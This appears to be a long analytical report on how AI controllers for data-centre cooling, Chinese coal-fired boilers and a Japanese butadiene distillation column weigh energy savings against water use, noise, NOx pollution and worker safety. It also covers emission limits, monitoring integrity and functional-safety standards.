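Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$, which is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, and $o_m$ is how far the unit's valve is open. $T_n$ is the temperature at cold-aisle sensor $n$, $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, and $\rho$ is the unpublished threshold. The constant $r_0$ keeps the total positive, and the $\beta$s are weights. The cold-aisle logarithm equals 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C, so the penalty begins below the limit and keeps growing above it.

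Because both limits are weighted penalties, the formula does not forbid 26 °C. Zhan and colleagues set each weight so that the four terms had a similar average size in the old data, so nobody had to decide how much a degree should count. When they multiplied the cold-aisle weight by 5 and by 10 on a small test rig, energy use hardly changed and the temperature stayed within its limit each time. They ran the controller in the commercial data centre for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 and report no violation of any safety or operational constraint.

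Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21% in the electricity used by the air-cooling units, not counting the chillers and outdoor equipment. In the best case, the units' electricity use fell from 4.3% of the servers' use to 3.4%, a saving of about 5 kW in a room with 550 kW of servers. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the chilled-water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some of the work to the equipment that supplies the chilled water. To check, they compared pump speeds and water temperatures before and after the controller took over in each room, and found no noticeable change.

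| | Google | Meta | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the equipment | Constraints set by staff, unpublished | Fixed range of temperature and humidity | Two temperature limits, as weighted penalties |
| Electricity | Objective | Objective | Objective, through fan speed and valve opening |
| Water consumption | Unmentioned | Stated goal, and a by-product of lower airflow | Named as an industry problem, but not in the objective |
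| Noise | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Load on the local grid | By-product of saving energy | By-product of saving energy | By-product of saving energy |

### Trading water for electricity

A site with cooling towers loses most of its cooling water to evaporation at the last stage, where the heat leaves the building. A dry cooler instead uses fans to blow outdoor air across sealed pipes. It evaporates no water, but it can't cool the liquid below the outdoor air temperature, so on hot days compressors often have to provide the remaining cooling.

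Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, calculate the trade-off between water and electricity use for a hypothetical site in Michigan with 200 MW of computing equipment. They rely mainly on two industry ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, and water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing. They multiply the computing load by each ratio to get the site's electricity and water use, then use a model of the state's grid to find which power stations would supply the extra demand and how much water those stations would consume.

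| Yearly totals | Water-cooled chiller | Air-cooled chiller | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 3.08 | 4.06 | 2.76 |
| Water consumed on site (million m³) | 6.45 | 0.21 | 3.20 |
| Water consumed at power stations (million m³) | 4.48 | 5.91 | 3.98 |
| Total water (million m³) | 10.93 | 6.12 | 7.19 |

Choosing the water-cooled chiller over the air-cooled one saves 0.98 TWh of electricity a year but uses 6.24 million cubic metres more water on site, or 6.4 litres for every kilowatt-hour saved. Power stations in this model consume about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, so generating less electricity offsets less than a quarter of the extra water use. The benefit to the grid is clearer, because the site's average demand falls from 464 to 352 MW.

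These figures describe an inefficient site. Alston and colleagues took the worst values in a US government range for midsize data centres, which gives the air-cooled site a PUE of 2.3, while the largest US companies average between 1.08 and 1.16. They gave the hybrid, which switches between outside air and a water-cooled chiller, the best values in its range for the hours it runs on outside air, so part of its advantage comes from that assumption. Measurements support the direction of the trade-off between energy and water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites data from Phoenix in which water-cooled chillers used less energy and more water than air-cooled systems. It also cites a 24-month trial in which a hybrid cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour without using more energy.

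The trade-off between water and electricity is sharpest on hot afternoons, when the grid is also under strain. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, cite Google's figures for a Central European climate, where evaporative cooling lowers the peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. In its worst hour, a site with 100 MW of servers would draw 110 MW with evaporative cooling, compared with 135 MW with an efficient dry system.

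A controller that minimises only electricity use gives no weight to how much water it uses. If it can either spray water or run compressors harder, it will spray whenever that saves any power, even in a drought. Mainly sites with hybrid equipment have both options, for example those with dry coolers that can spray water on hot days.

At other sites the same objective can save water, as it did with the airflow at Meta. Masanet notes that a site that switches off its chillers in cool weather saves electricity and can also save the water its cooling tower would have evaporated. If all the heat leaves through a tower, the tower's water use depends on the amount of heat, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers*. The electricity used by a chiller's compressor also becomes heat, so a more efficient chiller slightly reduces the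 water the tower evaporates. Newer AI servers may weaken the trade-off between electricity and water. Masanet calculates that if they accept cooling liquid at 45 °C, dry coolers can cool them without chillers until the outdoor air reaches about 40 °C.

None of this shows how Google's controller affected water use. Gasparik and colleagues quote a staff member who was amazed to see it use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. They give no figures for water use, and the effect on evaporation would depend on the outdoor equipment and the weather.

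### Public water systems on the hottest day

Data centres take a small share of public water over a whole year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres will withdraw 0.6 to 1.1% of the US public supply in 2030 if they keep using as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. Grist reports that even a projected tenfold rise in Phoenix would bring data centres' water use to only about 1% of residential use.

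A water utility, however, has to build for its busiest day. Sites that evaporate water do so mainly in hot weather, and Han and colleagues find that a data centre's water use on its peak day is often 6 times its daily average and sometimes more than 10 times. They calculate that 100 MW of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day (1.9 to 9.5 million litres). In the most recent national survey, from 2006, the average utility serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. They project that the country will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity between 2024 and 2030, compared with the roughly 1,000 million gallons a day that New York City uses.

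Data centres strain water supplies in particular towns. In Newton County, Georgia, a water authority representative responded to a data centre's request for 6 million gallons a day by saying "we just don't have the water". According to county records in Virginia, expanding one project's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to the surrounding area and hinder other development there.

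Local agreements now commonly fix how much water capacity a site may use and who pays for it. State laws often require large users to pay their share of upgrade costs. In Wisconsin, a developer requested 1.2 million gallons a day from a town with less than 2 million to spare, and is paying more than $100 million for the resulting upgrades. A technology company in Louisiana has committed up to $400 million to local water infrastructure. In Indiana, a data centre allocated 8 million gallons a day may have to run below full capacity until the supply arrives in 2031. More rules may follow, since Masanet counts over 120 local, state and federal policies on data-centre water that US authorities have introduced since January 2025.

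A data centre's operating company doesn't set its daily water allocation alone. The accounts of the Google, Meta and Chinese controllers don't mention such a limit among their constraints. The allocation mainly protects the utility's other customers. It does less to protect a river or an aquifer in a dry year, when the same number of gallons is a larger share of the remaining water.

### The companies' reply

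Technology companies answer that efficient sites and better designs reduce the harm. The company in Louisiana promises to use only "verified surplus water" and not to strain local supplies. Google told Axios that it chose air cooling for its first Arizona data centre because evaporative cooling in a region short of water "didn't align with our values" (*Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch*, 2026). Axios also carries an account that Google originally proposed evaporative cooling. The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona’s water budget* reports that Microsoft and the data-centre company CyrusOne are developing systems that use little or no water on site, but that these systems involve trade-offs in energy use.

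If the whole industry cut its water use per unit of computing by 10% every year, Han and colleagues' estimate of new capacity would fall sharply, to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day. The upper figure is still more than half of New York City's supply.

A closed loop recirculates the same water past the servers. Masanet estimates that filling one takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for a site with 100 MW of computing, about what 3 to 8 American homes use indoors in a year. But the heat still has to leave the building, and the outdoor equipment may evaporate water to remove it. The Indiana site has a closed loop, and its allocation of 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) a day is for evaporative cooling during the hottest weather. A closed loop therefore reduces the neighbours' water problem only if the outdoor equipment uses little or no water.

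### A price on water and a limit on power

Some researchers have begun to put water into the controller's own calculation. Guillen-Perez, Naug and their co-authors at Hewlett Packard Enterprise built a simulator, which Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues (2025), in *DCcluster-Opt*, describe, where users can add water to a weighted objective alongside cost and carbon. Ren and colleagues go further and let the weight change with local conditions. Their controller would solve this problem, here in slightly simplified notation:

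$$\min\sum_t\Big[\lambda_t w_t+\mu_t\,|b_t|+\nu_t\,C_t(p_t^*-p_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_t+f_t(p_t,w_t)+b_t\le P_t^{\max}$$

In each period $t$, $w_t$ is the water the site evaporates, $b_t$ is the power going into its batteries (negative when they discharge), $p_t$ is the power its servers draw, and $p_t^*$ is the power they would ideally draw. The function $f_t$ gives the power needed for cooling, which falls as water use rises, and $C_t$ measures the loss from slowing the servers down. The weights $\lambda_t$, $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ set how much water use, battery wear and slower computing count. $P_t^{\max}$ is the most power the site may draw from the grid.

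The controller treats the site's power limit, which protects the grid, as a hard constraint, but it protects the town's water mostly through a price, $\lambda_t$. The full model also caps the flow of water and the rate at which the site can refill its tank. Ren and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_t$ in a drought until the controller stops evaporating water. That works only while the site has another way to stay under its power limit. If the batteries are empty and the servers can't slow down any further, the controller has to use water however high the price. In their simulation of a Texas site where the servers couldn't slow down at all, evaporation became necessary when the battery was small and the power limit was tight. If there were a hard limit on water during droughts, the designers would have to decide in advance which servers to slow down instead.

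### Noise at the fence

Data centres can also disturb neighbours with noise, even where water is plentiful. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026) describes constant hum and generator noise from a data centre near residents of West Jordan, Utah. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports allegations by residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that a low hum from a Microsoft data centre is a nuisance and lowers the value of their homes. *Data Center Noise*, by the campaign group Quiet Communities, points to a further lawsuit, over noise from Elon Musk's data centre. These complaints are not evidence against AI control, since fans and generators also hum when ordinary rules control them.

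A controller with a water limit and no noise limit may rely more on dry cooling, which needs more fan power on hot days. That would reduce the strain on the local water supply but expose neighbours to more noise.

Copying the local noise ordinance into the constraint set might not be enough either, because the hum in Mount Pleasant is hard to measure. Noise limits often use A-weighted decibels, a scale that discounts deep sounds because the ear is less sensitive to them. It subtracts about 19 dB from a 100 Hz tone, so a 65 dB fan tone at that pitch counts as 46 and passes a limit of 50. Deep sounds also pass through walls more easily than high ones. A controller could therefore satisfy the ordinance while people indoors still heard the hum.

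## Coal-fired power stations in China: boiler limits and air pollution

A coal-fired power station releases most of its air pollution through a chimney, where an instrument can measure it. China requires continuous measurement at nearly all its large plants. Four Chinese stations have used DeepThermal, an AI controller that advises staff on burning coal more efficiently. Its designers put a weight on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form in hot flames, irritate the lungs and help form fine particles in the air.

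*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) names the four stations as Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu. The system only recommended settings, and the control-room operator made the adjustments. A screen showed the current value of each setting with the recommended value below it, in red or yellow if the two were far apart. In the test that Xianyuan Zhan later led in two Chinese server rooms, by contrast, the controller ran the cooling units itself.

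The boilers burn powdered coal, which enters with air through 20 to 48 openings and forms a large fireball. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine. Too little air leaves coal unburnt, while too much carries heat up the chimney. Very hot flames burn coal thoroughly but produce more NOx, so efficiency and clean air can conflict.

Like the server-room controller, DeepThermal learned from past records, using one to two years of them from each plant. The engineers first trained a network to simulate the boiler, using data from more than 800 sensors, and then trained the controller on a mixture of real records and simulated steps. They discarded simulated steps where a tiny change in the input changed the prediction a lot, and reduced the reward for steps unlike anything in the records. This kept the controller fairly close to what the plant's staff had done.

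### The price of nitrogen oxides

The reward at each step $t$ was a weighted objective:

$$r_t = 0.8\,\mathrm{Effi}_t + 0.2\,\mathrm{Emi}_t$$

$\mathrm{Effi}_t$ is combustion efficiency and $\mathrm{Emi}_t$ is the reduction in NOx emissions. Zhan and colleagues gave efficiency a weight of 0.8 because it is "the primary concern" for many power plants. They don't mention asking anyone outside the plants.

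The reward weights efficiency at 0.8 and emission reduction at 0.2, so a one-unit gain in efficiency can offset a loss of up to four units in emission reduction ($4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$).

How much extra pollution a gain in efficiency can offset depends on the units, which Zhan and colleagues don't give. If a unit of efficiency is 0.1 percentage points and a unit of emissions is 1 milligram of NOx per cubic metre of flue gas, a gain of half a percentage point offsets 20 mg/m³ of extra NOx. If a unit of emissions is 5 mg/m³ instead, the same gain offsets 100 mg/m³. So whoever scaled the two quantities had as much influence over the trade-off as whoever chose the weights.

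Efficiency also benefits people outside the company. Zhan and colleagues estimate that raising a 600 MW unit's efficiency by half a percentage point saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. Burning less coal releases less carbon dioxide and, other things equal, less of every other pollutant that coal produces.

### One budget for several limits

Zhan and colleagues used a constrained decision process that treated other requirements as constraints, naming load, internal pressure and temperature. Meeting the load means generating the power the grid requires. The pressure limit keeps pressure in the furnace slightly below the pressure outside, which normally stops flames and hot gas from blowing out where people work. Temperature limits mostly protect the boiler's tubes and the turbine.

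The paper gives these as examples, so the full list may be longer. It could include a pollution limit, since Zhan and colleagues write elsewhere that a boiler has to keep its pollutants "below a certain level". But they describe DeepThermal handling NOx only through the reward.

Each constraint has a cost $c_i$, which is positive when the plant violates it. The engineers added these costs together, with weights $\alpha_i$ based on experts' opinions, and limited only the total:

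$$\tilde c=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i c_i,\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le l$$

Experts decided how serious a pressure violation was compared with a temperature violation, and $l$ limited the total violations the controller could accumulate over time.

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the same kind of price as in the data-centre noise example, enforces the limit during training. In slightly simplified notation, the program maximises $R(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-l)$, where $R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, and updates the price like this:

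$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-l)\}$$

Here $\eta$ scales each update. With $l=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, an expected cost of 14 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.4, and a cost of 8 lowers it by 0.2.

Because the constraints share one penalty multiplier and one budget, a policy can violate one limit more if it violates another less. Suppose furnace pressure and steam temperature have equal weights and a shared budget of 10. A policy with a cost of 5 on each passes, but so does one with 9 on pressure and 1 on temperature, which separate budgets of 5 would rule out. Assuming a satisfied constraint has zero cost, running far below the temperature limit leaves no more room for pressure violations than just meeting it. In this example, protecting the tubes better would allow more risk to the people in the boiler house.

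If $l$ were zero, pooling would make no difference, since no cost could then be positive. Zhan and colleagues don't report the value of $l$ they used at the power stations. They published a test of the cost limit on a simulated running robot, where the total cost stayed within budgets of 30, 40 and 50. That test had only one cost, the force in the robot's joints, so there was no second cost to trade it against.

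Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) gave each constraint its own budget and multiplier in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. Their program counts the steps the plant spends outside each limit, so staying within one limit can't offset breaching another. They tested it on a simulated nuclear plant, where they added two limits on temperatures at a heat exchanger. These limits were meant to reduce wear and temperature swings, so the separate budgets still protected equipment.

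### What the boiler tests measured

At Nanning, engineers ran tests of 1 to 1.5 hours to compare the boiler before and after staff followed DeepThermal's advice, at loads of 270, 290 and 310 MW. Efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% respectively, while NOx stayed roughly stable. In one test at Langfang, at 200 MW, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99% and NOx fell from 128 to 119 mg/m³. Giving weight to efficiency therefore doesn't always worsen air pollution, especially if the old settings wasted fuel.

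At Nanning, the instruments measured NOx before the flue gas reached the clean-up reactor, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Henan province's drafting note for its proposed emission standard (河南省, 2026) gives a removal rate of 80 to 95% for these reactors. The size of the Langfang figures suggests that they also come from before the reactor. If so, and if the reactor removed a fixed 80%, the improvement there would have lowered NOx in the chimney from about 26 to 24 mg/m³.

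But as *Prediction of NOx Emissions in Thermal Power Plants* explains, the measured NOx concentration directly affects how much ammonia a plant injects. A plant that aims for a fixed NOx level in the chimney would respond to gas containing less NOx by injecting less ammonia, so the neighbours' air would be no cleaner.

The Nanning tests are decent evidence that staff could gain some efficiency for an hour without producing noticeably more NOx in the furnace. However, there was no parallel boiler for comparison, and an hour is too short to cover changes in coal or weather. The tests are also very little evidence about anyone's exposure, which depends on the reactor, the wind, the height of the chimney and where people live as well. The outside parties include people far from the plants as well as their neighbours. Tang, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Air pollution emissions from Chinese power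 plants*, cite an estimate that power plants caused 7.6% of the fine-particle pollution to which China's population was exposed in 2015.

### The limit at the chimney

The authorities limit NOx emissions regardless of the weight a controller gives them. In 2014 China introduced its ultra-low emission standards, which *Substantial emission reductions from Chinese power plants* describes as stricter than those of any other country. They cap particles, sulphur dioxide and NOx at 10, 35 and 50 mg/m³. The national standard now in force sets the NOx limit at 100 mg/m³, according to the Henan note, though researchers sometimes give the national legal limit as 50. Many provinces have used their power to set stricter limits.

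| Rule | NOx (mg/m³) | Ammonia (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| National standard of 2011, still in force | 100 | No limit |
| Henan's standard, since 2017 | 50, or 100 for two types of boiler | No limit |
| Draft national standard, 2026 | 50 | 8 |
| Henan's draft standard, 2026 | 30, or 40 for one type of boiler | 8 |

Henan's environment department is responsible for the province's new draft, which a team led by Zhengzhou University of Light Industry wrote. The team visited power plants and consulted company staff before publishing the draft for comment in May 2026. Its reason for acting was public health in a broad sense, since Henan has to meet a stricter national standard for the air people breathe. But it based the NOx limit of 30 mg/m³ largely on what existing equipment can achieve, rather than on how much NOx a particular town can tolerate.

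The averaging period matters as much as the numerical limit. Under Henan's draft, a plant breaks the limit if its average emissions over any clock hour exceed it. The note contrasts this with the US rule, which averages over 30 days of boiler operation, and the EU rule, which mainly uses monthly averages and has looser ceilings for days and hours. Under the US rule, a controller could offset an afternoon of high emissions with cleaner operation at other times, but it could not do so under Henan's draft.

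### Whether plants comply and report truthfully

Sxcoal's *China says 96% of coal power capacity meets ultra-low emission standards* (2026) attributes the figure to an official at the environment ministry. Measurements from the plants' own instruments broadly support it. Lab Manager's *China Is on Track to Meet Its Ultra-Low Emissions Goals for 2020* uses such measurements to report that power plants' yearly NOx emissions fell from 3.43 million tons in 2014 to 1.39 million in 2017. In Henan, 84 coal plants have recorded about 1.36 million valid hourly readings since the start of 2025, averaging 28.67 mg/m³. The province found hours above the limit at only a few plants.

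All of this depends on instruments that the companies run. Tang and colleagues describe safeguards against false reporting. Plants report hourly readings on public online platforms, local officials make random inspections at least every quarter, and companies that delete or forge data face heavy fines or criminal punishment. The monitoring network covered 96 to 98% of the country's fuel-burning power capacity between 2014 and 2017. Publishing the readings also gives outsiders some influence. Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China* discusses an experiment in which citizens pressed local regulators to enforce the rules.

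Satellites offer a check on the instruments in power station chimneys, and companies can't tamper with them. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China*, by Karplus, Zhang and Almond, compared sulphur dioxide data from the two sources around July 2014, when tighter national limits took effect. MIT's *Checking China's pollution by satellite* gives the sample as 256 plants in four provinces. The chimney instruments showed a fall of 13.9%, and the fall in the satellite data was on average about half as large.

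That gap alone doesn't prove cheating, since satellites also detect sulphur dioxide from factories and homes. More worryingly, the two sources agreed least in the regions with the toughest new limits, where plants had the most to gain from false readings, though something else about those regions could also explain the mismatch. The study predates most of the ultra-low retrofits and didn't examine NOx.

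The satellite evidence is more reassuring for NOx, though less specific. de Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, found that nitrogen dioxide over 18 polluted areas rose until about 2011 and then fell sharply. The trend agreed well with official emission totals up to 2014. Because those totals include traffic and industry as well as power plants, the agreement doesn't show that any individual station reported its emissions accurately.

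More recent cases show how a company can hide a violation. *Ministry names companies accused of falsifying pollution data* (Li, 2023) reports on six companies, including a carpet maker suspected of tampering with its water monitor. In 2025, Datong's environment bureau (大同市生态环境局) investigated an industrial furnace whose instrument had read 247.67 mg/m³ of sulphur dioxide at 4 a.m., above the permit limit of 200. That afternoon the company marked the reading as an instrument fault, but inspectors later tested the instrument in the same condition and found its error within the permitted range.

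Neither case involved a power station, but power stations can mark readings too. Henan's draft judges plants only under normal operating conditions and lets officials use any reading that the company has not marked under the national rules. Those exceptions are reasonable because instruments break, but they make the number of violations depend partly on how honestly staff mark the data.

### How a permit limit changes the weight

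Without an outside limit on emissions, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in DeepThermal's reward would determine how much the controller pollutes other people's air to save the company coal. When a limit is enforced at the chimney, the plant has to remove more NOx if the furnace produces more, and the company pays for the ammonia needed to do so.

According to the Henan note, lowering NOx from 50 to 30 mg/m³ at a station with two 330 MW units would take 75 to 80 more tonnes of ammonia a year, made from urea costing about 258,000 yuan. Removing an extra 20 mg/m³ from the furnace would presumably cost something similar. If allowing that extra NOx raised efficiency by half a point, a unit about as large as the two combined would save over 4,000 tons of coal. The saving would cover the urea as long as coal cost more than about 65 yuan a ton, and it costs several times that. A company could therefore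 obey the law and still have good reason to give NOx a low weight.

In that situation the permit protects the neighbours, and the weight mainly balances two of the company's costs. But a plant averaging 29 mg/m³ under a limit of 50 can let its emissions rise by 20 without exceeding it. Extra ammonia can also harm people, because some of it passes through the reactor unused and helps form fine particles outside. The current national standard doesn't limit ammonia, so a plant could reduce one pollutant by releasing more of another.

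The reactor also works poorly when the flue gas is too cool, as it tends to be at start-up and when the boiler runs at low load. 淮南市生态环境局's *淮南市工业源提质治理工作方案* (2026), a draft plan by the environment bureau of Huainan, a city in Anhui province, says that all seven of the city's coal plants have had ultra-low retrofits but that not all can remove NOx at every load. The plan would require them to heat the gas entering the reactor to at least 300 °C and keep NOx at or below 35 mg/m³ in all conditions, including start-up, by the end of June 2028. It would also limit escaping ammonia to 1.5 mg/m³. The problem could grow, since Sxcoal reports that coal plants are moving from steady high output to flexible operation at low load. When the reactor removes little NOx, the weight on furnace NOx directly affects how much leaves the chimney.

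Adding permit violations to the violations DeepThermal counts would help, but not if they all shared one allowance. A NOx violation could then use up allowance left over from pressure and temperature, and the long-run average could hide an hour above the limit. An hourly limit needs its own constraint, which the controller checks at every step.

### Emissions in later controllers

Recent research on power plants has mostly gone in other directions. *A Multi-Objective Optimization Framework That Incorporates Interpretable CatBoost* still treats a boiler's efficiency and its NOx as two goals to balance. Other work concentrates on the clean-up stage. *Machine Learning Prediction of NOx Emissions from Sewage Sludge Incineration* describes models that predict NOx from boilers burning coal and sludge, so that plants can dose ammonia more precisely. More precise dosing could protect outside parties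 without involving the combustion controller.

In *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants*, Ashraf and Dua (2025) use constraints that encode engineers' knowledge, so that the settings suggested for a 660 MW coal plant fit the way it normally runs. They optimise for efficiency, and cleaner air is a by-product. They estimate that similar improvements at 59 plants would avoid 156.4 million tons of carbon emissions over their lifetimes.

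Some controllers make reducing pollution the main goal. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system that the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy built for four gas turbines, partly to lower NOx. A controller for cement plants, described in *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), almost reverses DeepThermal's arrangement. It looks for settings that reduce NOx while checking that the quality and output of the cement clinker are maintained. Starting from normal operation, it lowered NOx by 34% on average, from 324 to 210 parts per million, without affecting clinker quality. It did much less when emissions were already low, and the results of trials designed to find its limits included a net rise of 18%.

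## A Japanese chemical plant and the functional-safety standards

Staff at the Chinese power stations could ignore DeepThermal's advice, but an AI controller in Yokkaichi, Japan, has been moving two valves on a distillation column by itself since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas that can cause cancer and is used to make synthetic rubber. A large leak could kill workers and reach people living nearby, but the controller's stated goals are to keep the liquid level steady, use less steam and make a good product.

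The companies behind the controller rely on separate equipment to prevent accidents if it fails. Engineers design such equipment under standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong. The standards offer methods for deciding how reliable the equipment has to be. The required reliability depends on whose death or injury the operating company counts, and how often it is prepared to tolerate one.

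### The column and its two valves

ENEOS Materials, which runs the plant, was a division of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a supplier of industrial control systems, developed the controller's algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is a form of reinforcement learning.

Distillation separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so small disturbances can spoil the product. The column's heat comes from recovered waste heat and from steam, which takes energy to make. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that control-room operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat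 as possible. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that conventional automatic control had failed at this job, partly because weather changes kept disturbing the column.

The controller works within 5% of the target level, and the staff would like to narrow that to 2%. In the two companies' joint announcement (Yokogawa, 2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara institute calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. The companies' accounts don't include the function, so outsiders can't tell whether the 5% band is a hard constraint, or how much steam a deviation would have to save to be worthwhile.

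### From simulator to direct control

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. They then checked its behaviour and retrained it if they couldn't explain what it did or saw no clear energy benefit. For about six months, control-room operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller began moving the valves directly only after that period.

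In the first test of direct control, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without anyone taking over and without any product outside the specification. Over the following year it kept the column stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. The companies say it uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant is presumably smaller.

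All these figures come from the two companies. Control Global's article reports a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at Yokogawa's customer conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The companies' accounts also don't fully match. The 2023 announcement presents the model's ability to stay in use after a maintenance shutdown as a strength, but Yokogawa later described a new version that started after the shutdown.

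Four years of routine use is still good evidence that the controller does its job, since a company would be unlikely to keep one that spoiled its butadiene, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of accidents. Four years will usually pass without a fatal accident whether a plant averages one every 100 years or one every 10,000.

Fixed rules limited what the controller could do. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which automatically block or stop an operation in dangerous conditions. Yoshiro Sakura, the manager who gave the talk, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

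Control-room operators could also stop the AI and go back to conventional control. Staff told Yokogawa that they'd had no worries, because they had this option and the plant had safety instrumentation. But during the 35 days, one staff member received several calls from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it operated the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. At least some operators seem to have been unsure whether they were allowed to stop it.

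### What the Japanese guidelines require

The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) gives examples of how Japanese companies assess AI in plants. Its publisher, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, consists of three government bodies responsible for industry, fire safety and labour. One example is a reinforcement-learning system by Yokogawa and JSR for a distillation column. This is very probably the Yokkaichi controller, at the stage when it only gave advice.

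The summary sorts each system's requirements into "risk avoidance" and "performance". For this system, risk avoidance means keeping the equipment within its allowable safety specifications, so the engineers restrict the system's output to a matching range. Performance means using energy more efficiently than before. In a similar case from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the system adjusts a plant directly. Its limits also come from the design of the equipment, and its performance measure converts production and energy efficiency into money. It must also signal when the plant enters conditions outside its training.

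Limits on equipment also protect people, but only from harms that begin when equipment leaves its permitted range. For example, a column that goes far beyond its pressure rating can burst and kill whoever is nearby. But vapour can seep from a worn seal at normal pressure without breaking any of these limits.

The council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) define risk avoidance more broadly, as reducing the risk of "human suffering and economic damage" from an AI system's misjudgments. The guidelines adapt a general Japanese guideline on machine learning that has a third category, fairness, which the council marks as not applicable to plants. That is understandable if fairness means not discriminating between job applicants, since a program that predicts pipe thickness doesn't evaluate applicants. But the category would also have been a natural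 place to ask how a controller divides risk between people inside the plant and people outside it.

Neighbours appear in the guidelines as people to whom the company has to explain its safety activities, along with regulators. The company also has to show evidence that it developed the AI properly, and build consensus. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's overview, *プラント保安分野のAI導入促進の取り組み*, lists the difficulty of explaining AI safety to municipalities and residents among the obstacles companies face. Residents who hear an explanation may well object and get something changed, but the company has normally chosen the limits by then.

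The guidelines came from a working group of plant companies and experts on safety and AI. According to Yokogawa, the project at Yokkaichi started partly because Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of the rubber business already knew each other from the committee that wrote the guidelines. Their practical knowledge probably improved the text, and nothing suggests that either of them distorted it. But members of the same small group wrote the national guidance and ran the first big trial.

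### The layers around the controller

According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition of the guidelines also clarified how AI assessment relates to traditional hazard analysis. In a hazard analysis, a team studies what could go wrong at a site, whom it would hurt and what prevents it. The results determine what the separate safety equipment must do.

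The main standard for that equipment in chemical plants is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies the more general IEC 61508 to the process industries. Its guidance on reliability, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), shows a plant surrounded by layers of protection:

1. ordinary control and monitoring, which is where FKDPP belongs;
2. prevention, which includes alarms that staff respond to, mechanical devices and safety instrumented systems;
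3. mitigation, which limits the damage once something has gone wrong;
4. the plant's own emergency response, such as evacuation;
5. the community's emergency response, such as emergency broadcasts.

A safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down in dangerous conditions, has its own sensors, logic and valves. According to *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels (SILs)*, it consists of one or more safety functions, each guarding against one hazard. On a distillation column, for example, one function might cut off the steam when the pressure gets too high.

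This arrangement lets engineers use AI without having to prove that a neural network is safe. The first edition of the guidance, published in the UK as the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), requires a protection layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold and work independently of the other layers. Engineers can give an ordinary control system only limited credit for reducing risk, less than the lowest grade of safety function would get, so they can assume that the controller will sometimes fail.

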